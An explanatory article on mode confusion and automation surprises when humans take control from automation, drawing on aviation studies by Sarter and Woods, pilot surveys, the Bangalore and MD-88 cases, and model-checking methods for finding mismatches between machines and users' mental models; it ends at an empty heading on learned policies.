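# Mode confusion and automation surprises when humans take control from automation

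## What modes, mode awareness and automation surprise mean

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes an automated system is in one state but it is actually in another. Human factors researchers have studied it since the 1980s, first in airliner cockpits and later in cars and robots. It matters a great deal when a person takes control of a moving machine from automation, because that person has to start from whatever the automation was doing to it.

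Even a television remote can cause mode confusion. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a universal remote control with buttons that select the television, the stereo, the video recorder or the cable box. Someone selects the recorder, starts a film, and then gets a phone call. They press "mute" and nothing happens, because the remote is still set to the recorder and "mute" is a television command. No light or button position shows the current setting, so the user has to remember which device they selected last.

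The remote's four settings are modes. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how the system behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. The operator is the person who supervises the system and may take control of it, on board or from a distance. Pressing "mute" was a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The viewer lacked mode awareness, which is knowledge of the active mode, its targets and what the automation will do next. In an aircraft, a target might be the altitude or speed the automation is steering toward. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

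Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as a system's "manner of behavior". They point out that each component of a complex system has its own set of modes, so the status of the whole system is a list of all the active ones. For example, one mode may hold an aircraft's heading while another takes it down to a new altitude. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, add that a pilot can select some modes in advance. These modes are "armed", which means they have no effect until some criterion is met and they become active. A pilot who reads only the active modes therefore misses part of what is about to happen.

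Authors disagree on how to use these terms. Joshi and colleagues treat "automation surprises" as a more general name for mode confusion, and Andre and Degani call the phrase ill-defined. It helps to separate the two because mode confusion is a false belief that can last for many minutes without consequence, while an automation surprise is an event, often the one that exposes the belief. Loss of situational awareness is broader than either, since a pilot can lose track of terrain, weather or fuel in an aircraft with no automation. Startle is a brief bodily reaction to something sudden, and it can happen to an operator who knows the mode.

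### From text editors to cockpits

The idea of mode error comes from the study of everyday slips. The psychologist Donald Norman collected and classified these slips, and his *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) gives the computer text editor as the typical case of mode error. Letters typed in the editor's input mode become text, but in command mode they act as instructions, and people regularly typed for one mode while in the other. Norman named four things that affect how likely the error is: how similar the modes are, whether the system marks them explicitly, how well the marking cues the right response, and how similar the modes' required responses are. People seldom confuse two modes that require completely different actions.

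Norman divided errors into mistakes, where the person forms the wrong intention, and slips, where the intention is right but the execution fails. Mode errors fit this division awkwardly because Norman listed them among the slips but traced them to a wrong classification of the situation, which is also how he explained many mistakes. The viewer with the remote wanted a sensible thing and pressed the correct button for it, but had a false belief about the machine. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, concludes that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input in different ways, so it is not simply a human error or a machine failure.

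The problem became more dangerous in the airliners of the 1980s. Computer screens replaced many of the dials in these "glass cockpits", and a flight management system could fly a programmed route from takeoff through landing. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about workload and errors. Wiener concluded in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and made new and more serious errors possible.

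Wiener also liked to say that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often ask three questions: what is it doing, why, and what will it do next? Many later readers found the remark in Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, who added a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" This question makes sense in an airliner because the mode may have changed without anybody pressing a button, which doesn't happen with a remote control.

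### Automation that changes mode by itself

A person who flies by hand needs to understand the aircraft. Under supervisory control, the operator chooses modes and targets while the automation does the moment-to-moment steering, so the operator must also understand the automation. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, describe the supervisor as needing two mental models, one of the process under control and one of the automation that controls it. Poor training or poor feedback can make either model inaccurate.

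Sarter and Woods argued that the older concept of mode error was inadequate for this kind of work. The devices Norman described reacted only to their users. A flight management system changes mode when the pilot commands it, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the software acts to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. An indirect mode change is one that the operator did not command at that moment. Sarter and Woods therefore defined mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Research on cars often uses the term more narrowly. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the driver's awareness of the current automation mode, which leaves out Wiener's third question.

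Rodriguez and colleagues give an example of an indirect change in a partly invented system based on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. The aircraft is descending along a programmed path toward an altitude below which a speed limit applies. If it is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the software levels the aircraft off until its speed falls to three knots under the limit, then resumes the descent. The pilot commands none of this. A warning message appears and later disappears, but the part of the display that announces the active mode does not change.

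An indirect mode change can also alter what the pilot's next input will do. Sarter and Woods attribute the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore partly to such a change. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had entered earlier, which put the automation into an altitude acquisition mode. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode activates OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the target speed by adjusting pitch. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending very fast. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know about the first mode change, and the selection is hard to explain otherwise.

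Autonomy of this kind makes it possible to commit a mode error by doing nothing. The errors Norman described were errors of commission, in which the person did something wrong, because someone who has lost track of a text editor's mode does no harm until they press a key. An automated aircraft keeps flying, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode can let it fly into trouble by failing to intervene. Sarter and Woods call this an error of omission. It is harder to catch because a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time and the pilot has no recent action to reconsider.

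Pilots seem to discover such errors late. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that crews generally notice a misjudgement when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays of the automation's status. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter considered surprises most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behavior is weak.

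Many pilots have experienced mode errors and automation surprises. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% said they had at some time inadvertently selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. These figures reveal little about how often such events happen or how often they are dangerous. The problem is not limited to the first glass cockpits. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw writes that interfaces on the most recent jets have changed little and that mode confusion still contributes to safety events. He blames the lack of change on economics, since a redesigned cockpit brings training costs, certification risk and the possible loss of a common pilot qualification across aircraft types.

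### The stages of a takeover

In a takeover, control passes from automation to a human, and in a return it passes back. Degani experienced both while driving on a rainy night. In slow traffic, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control and go 60. He drove like that for about ten miles and forgot that the cruise control was engaged, and nothing in that type of car indicated that it was. At his exit he lifted his foot, meaning to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a busy intersection. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed and the car surged. He lost control of it as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

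Inaccurate mental models cannot fully explain mode confusion, although *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to them. Andre and Degani point out that the cruise control's switches look the same whether the system is merely on or is engaged and overridden. A driver who understood the design completely but did not remember the last few miles still could not have predicted what would happen when he lifted his foot.

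At any point in such a sequence, the operator can be wrong about the automation's current behavior, the targets and next steps it is set up to pursue, or the commands it has already given that have not yet taken effect. Which of these matters most changes as the takeover proceeds.

While **supervising**, the operator may not notice that the active mode has changed, that another mode is armed, or that a target somebody entered long ago is still in force.

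Deciding to step in depends mostly on intention, because the operator has to predict whether the automation will handle what lies ahead. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Despite stepping in early, novices often placed the robot's new waypoints badly and sent it on detours, whereas experts guided it away from the points where it failed.

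When control switches, the commands already given matter most. Whoever takes control inherits the machine's speed, its throttle setting and perhaps a half-finished maneuver, all at once. In the Bangalore crash, the engines were at idle when the crew understood their situation, and understanding it did not restore thrust. The operator can also be wrong about whether the switch has happened.

A period of **shared or full manual control** follows. An operator may believe they have full control when it is shared. In many robots the automation keeps some authority over the final command. A common method is blending, which computes the command as a weighted mix of the human's input and the automation's. The weights can shift from moment to moment. The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers the operator's goal and divides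 authority according to how certain that inference is. The operator can then also be wrong about the machine's estimate of their goal. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes that the user usually cannot see this estimate.

The last stage is the **return**, when the operator can be wrong about whether the automation has resumed control and about which target it will pursue when it does. Degani was wrong about whether it had resumed control, and its target was a speed he had chosen more than ten miles back, in different weather.

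### Learned policies, and other meanings of "mode"

Engineers defined and named the modes of the machines described so far. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on data to turn sensor readings, and often a verbal instruction, into actions. The network might receive camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and the words "put the cup on the shelf", and output motor commands. Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that often covers about a second of motion, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the network computes another. No engineer has defined a state named "reaching" or "letting go", so a display has no mode label to show except that the policy is running. An operator who takes over in the middle of a chunk interrupts actions that the network has already chosen but the robot has not yet performed.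 The operator also cannot assume that the robot will do what it did last time, because some policies have multi-peaked outputs, with several distinct likely choices for the same scene.

Robotics papers also use "mode" and "multimodal" with other meanings, so a robot they call multimodal may have only one mode of the kind that matters for mode confusion. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, so roboticists call an output with several peaks "multimodal". The word also describes systems that take in several kinds of input, as in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control*. In the review by Dönmez Özkan and colleagues, "multi-modal" feedback reaches a person through several senses, for example as a sound, a vibration in the seat or a scent.

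## What pilots did not know about their own automation

The crew at Bangalore did not find out what their automation was doing until ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods tested airline pilots in a simulator on what they knew about the system they flew with, to find such gaps before they cause an accident.

In an initial survey, 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline answered a question about times when the flight management system had surprised them. One pilot described a descent that did not start on its own. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute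 to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. They then built the kinds of problems they had found into a simulated 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, on a part-task trainer, which is a ground simulator for practising with the flight management system. Fourteen flew the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it and had no glass cockpit experience, though they averaged more than 5,000 hours in other aircraft. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, and an observer recorded what each pilot did and said. Some tests were events the pilot had to handle, and others were questions about what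 the pilot would do or expected to see.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The difficulties came in unusual situations, including some where a pilot would need to take control from the automation quickly.

### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

To abort a takeoff, a pilot has to take back control of the engines from the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers. On the 737-300, the right way to do this depends on the aircraft's speed. The pilot starts the takeoff by advancing the levers and pressing a button. The autothrottle then pushes the levers to takeoff thrust, and the mode display reads "N1", the name of the engine speed the autothrottle is targeting. At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold). From then on the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are and the pilot can move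 them.

At 40 knots the autothrottle is still in N1 mode. If the pilot only pulls the thrust levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again, so the pilot must disconnect it as well.

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the throttles back, use the reversers and brake manually. None of them mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have been necessary at 40 knots but not above 64 knots, when the aircraft is in a different mode.

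When the researchers asked specifically about disconnecting, three pilots realized they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Only four of the 20 pilots had named the step unprompted, and three of those knew the reason for it. The fourth thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

The result is limited because the pilots described an abort but did not carry one out. A pilot who felt the levers moving forward might have held them back or reached for the disconnect switch. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not understand the autothrottle has no reason to expect the levers to move. The pilots also answered before the takeoff began and had been told not to hurry, whereas a real abort would give them much less time to remember the missing step.

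### Leaving approach mode and noticing a lost signal

On its final approach, an airliner can follow two radio beams. The localizer guides it to the runway's centerline, and the glideslope guides it down. Once the 737-300's approach mode has captured both, the buttons a pilot would normally press to hold an altitude or fly a new heading have no effect. The pilot can leave the mode in three ways: pressing the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retuning a radio, or switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering commands.

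Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would leave the mode if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two of them, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one correct way and at least one wrong one, such as pressing the approach button a second time. In the report's discussion section, however, the number of pilots who gave a wrong method is fourteen, not seven.

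This was also only a question, but six pilots in the earlier survey had reported the same problem on airline flights. In one case, a controller suddenly told a crew on final descent to maintain altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried the altitude and heading modes, but neither would engage, so they finally turned off all the automatic flight systems. They got control of the aircraft, but only after wasting time on two methods that could not have worked.

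Many pilots also could not predict what the mode display would show. Five expected both N1 and THR HOLD during the takeoff roll, twelve expected only one of them, and three expected neither. Only five knew that the go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet above the ground. A pilot who does not know which message should appear has little chance of noticing that it is missing.

In the glideslope test, the observer made the glideslope signal fail in the simulator at about 3,000 feet, after the aircraft had captured it. The glideslope indication and the flight director's steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, even though they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods observed these delays but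 did not measure them.

About half the pilots (54%) could explain the consequences of the failure. Only 15% knew that the effects are different below 1,500 feet, where the failure makes both autopilots disconnect. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pilots if 13 answered, but not if all 20 did, so some probably did not answer these questions.

The pilots made mistakes in flying the simulator as well as in answering questions. Eight of the 20 engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, which the system requires, and could not understand why the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once but forgot to engage a mode that would use it.

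### Wrong mental models, opaque displays and inert knowledge

Sarter and Woods proposed two main causes. The first is that pilots have wrong or incomplete mental models of the automation. For example, some pilots believed that selecting a new mode would take the aircraft out of approach mode. In much of ordinary flying, selecting a new mode does replace the current one, so a pilot could hold this belief for years without discovering the exception.

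The second cause is opaque displays, which make it hard to see what the automation is doing even when the information is somewhere in the cockpit. In the 737-300, the active modes appear on one display and the programmed route on another. Some targets are on the control panel and others are on computer pages that the pilot has to call up. The pilot has to combine all of this, often while busy with other work. The lost glideslope was instead hard to notice because the main display indicated the failure only by removing something.

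A clearly displayed mode does not help a pilot who is not looking at it. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described a study, with results published in 2001, that tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and showed them false mode indications to see whether they noticed. According to Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, crews usually spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the mode display. They also cite research that offers a reason. Pilots who engage a mode themselves can usually tell that it worked from the movement of the throttles and the aircraft's response. Relying on these cues is reasonable for changes pilots have commanded, but it does little to help them notice an unexpected indirect mode change.

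The two causes can reinforce each other. A pilot with a wrong mental model needs feedback to correct it, and an opaque display gives very little. Pilots can also avoid the parts of the system they do not understand by using a few familiar methods, so they may not notice what they don't know until something unusual happens. After the simulator flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." The study did not compare displays or kinds of training, so its results do not show how much each cause contributes.

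Some pilots had the right knowledge but did not use it, including the three who remembered the autothrottle only when the researchers asked about it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when a situation calls for it. They had seen the same thing while watching crews train. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but have difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one.

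Inert knowledge makes it hard to test whether someone is ready to take over. If an examiner asks whether the autothrottle must be disconnected below 64 knots, the question reminds the pilot of the autothrottle, but there may be no such reminder in a real aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted pilots to practise using their knowledge in situations where they would need it, instead of just learning more facts about the system.

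Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in the more advanced Airbus A320 when Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full-mission simulation of it for *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. Pilots seemed more likely to have occasion to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's automation acts more independently and its parts are more closely linked.

### How often surprises happen in service

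Sarter and Woods filled an hour with events that most pilots rarely meet, so their study does not show how often automation surprises people on ordinary flights. The evidence on that comes mostly from surveys. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017) and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one every 110 flights for the median pilot, who made 28 flights a month. *Models of Automation Surprise*, by de Boer and Dekker, explains that the same survey asked pilots to think of the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

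Albano and colleagues surveyed 145 pilots in Brazil in 2021, most of whom flew the Boeing 737. They reported an average of about two episodes of mode confusion a year. A third had experienced none in the previous year, and about half had experienced one to three. Avi-Go's news summary *Automation Surprise* credits what appears to be this survey to a researcher named Joris Field, but the figures match those of Albano and colleagues.

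These rates are rough because they depend on memory and the pilots chose whether to take part. Pilots who remember a striking surprise may be more willing to answer a survey about surprises, which would inflate the rates. But pilots cannot report a mode confusion they never discovered, so those cases would be missing from the count. The two surveys also asked about different things, since an automation surprise can have causes other than mode confusion.

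Of the Brazilian pilots, 81% chose descent, approach or go-around as the phase of flight most prone to mode confusion. In these phases the aircraft is often close to the ground and the crew is busy, so a pilot who has to take over has less time to work out what the automation was doing. Almost nine in ten pilots thought the modes controlling altitude and speed were the most confusing.

### Are most surprises harmless?

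The surveys give considerable support to the objection that pilots notice most surprises quickly and correct them without harm. De Boer and Hurts found that fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or flight path, and de Boer and Dekker report only one case of damage to an aircraft. In Brazil, 81 of the 145 pilots said their last episode had not affected the flight. Another 40 had to correct the vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or had to go around. One pilot selected "accident" but gave no details.

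In both surveys, most pilots also said they had noticed the problem themselves. But the Dutch survey asked about moments when the pilot had exclaimed in surprise, so it was bound to find mainly cases that the pilot had noticed.

Automation surprises look more serious in incident reports. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 reports of automation surprises that US airline crews filed in 2012. In 64% of the reports, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of all cases and in 69% of those where the aircraft went off course. In the Dutch and Brazilian surveys, no pilot said that a controller had discovered the problem.

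The difference probably arises because crews file these reports voluntarily and have more reason to report a surprise that caused trouble. The reports therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of all surprises is serious, but they show that a crew can fail to notice a surprise until the aircraft is well away from where it should be.

A low risk per surprise can also add up across an airline. De Boer and Hurts estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. An airline with 1,000 pilots would then have roughly 330 to 1,000 such events a year, or perhaps half that if both pilots in a cockpit counted the same event. Very few would end in an accident, but the harm from a surprise depends partly on how much time and altitude the crew has left to respond.

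Many automation surprises also lead to a takeover. In the incident reports where Trippe and Mauro could identify the level of automation before and after the event, pilots switched to manual control 45% of the time. In the other cases, they recovered with some automation still on. A pilot who takes over after a surprise has just learned that they misunderstood what the automation was doing, and may still not understand it.

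### What pilots blame

Pilots may misjudge why a surprise happened. In the Dutch survey, 63% listed a system malfunction among the causes of their last automation surprise. Because aircraft systems seldom fail, De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a sign that pilots do not understand the system, though they had no maintenance records to check individual cases against. The incident reports are consistent with this interpretation. Where Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise, they traced 66% of cases to pilots' errors in operating the automation and only 24% to the automation or another technical system. Many of the pilots' errors were themselves triggered by something else, and in about half of these cases the crew was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

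Another theory is that surprises happen because operators become complacent, trusting reliable automation too much and no longer checking it. De Boer and Dekker argue against this because too much trust or complacency made up only 38 of the 315 causes the Dutch pilots listed for 180 surprises, and 59% of the pilots said the surprise had not changed their trust in the system. I think this evidence is weak because complacent people often do not know they are complacent, and the theory allows for complacency to be unconscious.

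### Does experience help?

The surveys suggest that pilots partly outgrow these problems. De Boer and Hurts found that automation surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience. In Brazil, 53% of pilots with more than 12,000 hours reported no mode confusion in the previous year, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 4,000.

More experienced pilots do not necessarily understand the automation better. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked them to explain what had happened. They analyzed answers from 178 pilots, who each read about three of five events. The captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. None of flying experience, experience with automation or source of training predicted how well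 the pilots explained the events.

The event made a much bigger difference. In the easiest case, an aircraft turned toward the localizer too sharply and flew through it, and 83% of the pilots gave only correct explanations. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way, so ordinary flying knowledge was enough. In another case, a pilot entered a lower altitude just as the aircraft was starting to capture the previous one, and the aircraft kept climbing. The share who gave only correct explanations fell to 49%, because manual flying has nothing comparable. The pilot at Bangalore had also entered a new altitude during a capture. The share was lowest, at 21%, for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions, where the explanation depends on calculations that the computer does not show.

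The test measured pilots' ability to explain events, some of which may not have applied to the aircraft they were flying at the time. A captain who cannot explain a surprise may still recover from it better than a first officer. The lack of a statistical relationship also does not prove that experience has no effect.

Experience may reduce surprises mainly by teaching pilots which methods to use. The simulator study by Sarter and Woods contains some evidence for this. When pilots had to fly outward along a line from a radio beacon, nearly all of the experienced ones used a control panel method that was faster and easier, while most of the trainees tried to program the computer. But half of the experienced pilots had difficulty with the computer method when they tried it, because they had learned a good way to do the job without learning how the alternative worked.

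This hardly matters on an ordinary flight, because the pilot can choose the familiar method. But in a takeover, the pilot may have to start from a mode they have avoided for years.

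## Checking a design for mode confusion with state machines

Sarter and Woods found gaps in pilots' knowledge by testing them on an aircraft that airlines were already flying. Engineers can find some of the same problems before anyone uses a design. They compare a description of how the machine works with one of how its user probably thinks it works.

Each description is a finite state machine, with a list of states, a list of inputs and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of the two. An input can be a user action, such as pressing a button, or an event, such as reaching an altitude. The user's version is normally much smaller, since people can operate equipment well without knowing everything about it.

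The analyst first decides which user state, h(m), should go with each machine state m. The analyst then starts the machine model and the user model in matching states, gives them the same inputs, and records the pair (m, u) at each step, where u is the user's state. The design passes if u = h(m) for every pair that some sequence of inputs can reach. Any other reachable pair is a potential mode confusion, and the inputs that lead to it show how it would happen. Searching all the reachable states automatically is called model checking.

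### A cruise control and its driver

The cruise control that surprised Degani on the exit ramp is small enough to check by hand. Andre and Degani divide it into five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table below gives these levels short names and shows which state follows each input. A dash means nothing changes. This convention comes from *Case Study*, Cole's teaching slides about a very similar controller.

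| State | On/off switch | "Set speed" | Press accelerator | Foot off, speed falls to set speed | Brake | "Resume" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Ready | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ready (on, no set speed) | Off | Active | – | – | – | – |
| Active (system controls speed) | Off | – | Override | – | Waiting | – |
| Override (engaged, but driver is going faster) | Off | – | – | Active | Waiting | – |
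| Waiting (set speed in memory, driver in control) | Off | – | – | – | – | Active |

Suppose the driver has a simpler model with only two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". "Set speed" and "resume" give control to the car, and pressing either pedal or switching the system off takes it back. "The car controls the speed" should correspond to Active, and "I control the speed" to the other four states. On Degani's drive, the system and the driver's model would have changed states as follows.

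| Input | Machine | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with the system switched on | Ready | I control the speed |
| Press "set speed" at 40 mph | Active | The car controls the speed |
| Press the accelerator and go 60 mph | Override | I control the speed |
| Lift the foot, speed falls to 40 mph | Active | I control the speed |

The last pair is a disagreement. If Degani had never pressed "set speed", the system would still have been in Ready when he lifted his foot, and the car would have coasted down the ramp as he intended. Lifting his foot has two different results, depending on whether he had pressed that button more than ten miles earlier.

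The driver's model is already faulty one step before the surprise. In Override the driver does control the speed, so the two descriptions agree. But the model treats Override and Ready as the same state, although they respond differently when the driver lifts their foot. A user can safely merge two machine states only if every input takes both to states that also match.

Degani may not have believed the simple rule, but he had forgotten the setting, which has the same effect. Andre and Degani therefore require that the display let users track the machine's state without relying on memory. In this car, a light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would have distinguished Override from Ready.

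### Error, blocking and augmenting states

Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann turned this kind of comparison into a general test in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They call a user model and the user's display together adequate if running the model alongside the machine never produces an error state, a blocking state or an augmenting state.

In an error state, the user's model indicates one mode and the machine is in another. The last row of Degani's drive is an example.

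In a blocking state, the user can trigger a mode change that is missing from the user's model. For example, a driver who believes that braking erases the set speed does not know that pressing "resume" after braking would make the car accelerate, and might press it by accident. The Boeing pilots who knew no way to leave approach mode were in a similar position, because they could have left it by retuning a radio.

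An augmenting state is the reverse, where the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. The driver with the two-state model has this problem in Ready, where "resume" does nothing because there is no set speed to return to. A driver who presses it and lifts their foot off the accelerator expects the car to hold its speed, but it slows down. Pilots had the same problem when they pressed the altitude and heading buttons in approach mode.

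An adequate model can still leave out many details. For example, the driver does not need to know how the system moves the throttle, because that does not affect which mode comes next.

### The MD-88 that climbed through 5,000 feet

In a NASA study by Everett Palmer, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One MD-88 crew was climbing to 5,000 feet, and the captain had armed the autopilot to stop climbing there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to altitude capture, a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. This indirect mode change also disarmed the instruction to stop climbing at 5,000 feet.

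A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the rate of climb. A few seconds earlier, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of altitude capture and left nothing armed to end the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed and then disarmed, so he still misunderstood the automation. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

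In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tested whether a program could find this scenario. His description of the autopilot has two variables: the mode controlling the climb (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether the instruction to stop is armed. Four rules describe what the pilot can do (select one of three modes, or press the arming button), and two describe events (coming near the chosen altitude and arriving at it). The description contains no actual altitudes or speeds.

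The pilot's mental model adds a single yes-or-no variable, the belief that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this model, only the pilot or arrival at the altitude can end the capture. The program checks one condition in every reachable state:

belief = (stop is armed) or (mode is altitude capture)

The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds, and it was the sequence from Palmer's simulator. The pilot arms the autopilot to level off at an altitude, then selects vertical speed as the aircraft nears it. The pilot still believes the aircraft will level off, but the autopilot has nothing armed.

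Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already analyzed the same problem by hand and proposed keeping the stop armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude and begins to hold it. With this change, turning the wheel would still have changed the mode, but the aircraft would have leveled off at 5,000 feet.

When Rushby checked the repaired design, he found that a pilot who selected altitude hold partway through the climb would now disarm the level-off without expecting to. He reversed that part of the repair and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the arming button again during altitude capture, they would think they had canceled the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby disabled the button in that mode. The program then searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

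For that last change, Rushby added the same exception to the mental model, so he assumed the pilot knows that the button does nothing near the chosen altitude. If a pilot does not know this, altitude capture becomes an augmenting state.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flips the pilot's belief at random. The check failed in many ways until he added a light showing when the stop was armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. Real pilots may not look every time. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, although the display highlighted each change with a green box.

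Rushby started from a known incident and did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so his first result mainly shows that the method can reproduce a known problem. Finding the flaw in Leveson and Palmer's repair is more impressive because they had not reported it, although they had warned that the repair might conflict with other design goals.

The method has also worked on a larger design. Joshi and colleagues analyzed part of a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Rosenkrans reports that they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and surprising ways to enter and leave unusual modes.

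### What the check leaves out

Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model, so the analyst has to assume one. Rushby argued that a plausible model, perhaps taken from training materials, is enough for finding designs that invite errors. This is reasonable when the check finds a problem, but a design that passes has passed only for users who think as the analyst assumed. Airline pilots explain the same automation in very different ways.

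The check also leaves out much of what makes a takeover hard. Rushby acknowledged that it cannot detect problems caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model, which would include the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found. It also does not model time, so the analysis of the MD-88 would be the same if the captain had had a minute to notice the mode change instead of a tenth of a second.

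Later researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that includes time. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds probabilities of human error, which help to separate likely problems from unlikely ones.

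Checking also becomes harder as a system grows, because the number of states multiplies. Rushby's variables allow 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, but adding ten independent on/off settings would raise this to 16,384. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path, according to Rosenkrans, and several are active at once. Numerical variables such as altitude add even more states, which is why Rushby replaced altitude with two events, "near" and "arrived".

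This kind of simplification leaves far fewer states to search, and even when Rushby wrote, programs could routinely search tens of millions. His simplified model allows some impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. These can cause false alarms, but they cannot make the search miss a mismatch of the kind he was looking for. The analyst still has to know which distinctions matter, and for an autopilot the design documents provide them.

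### Finite summaries of learned policies

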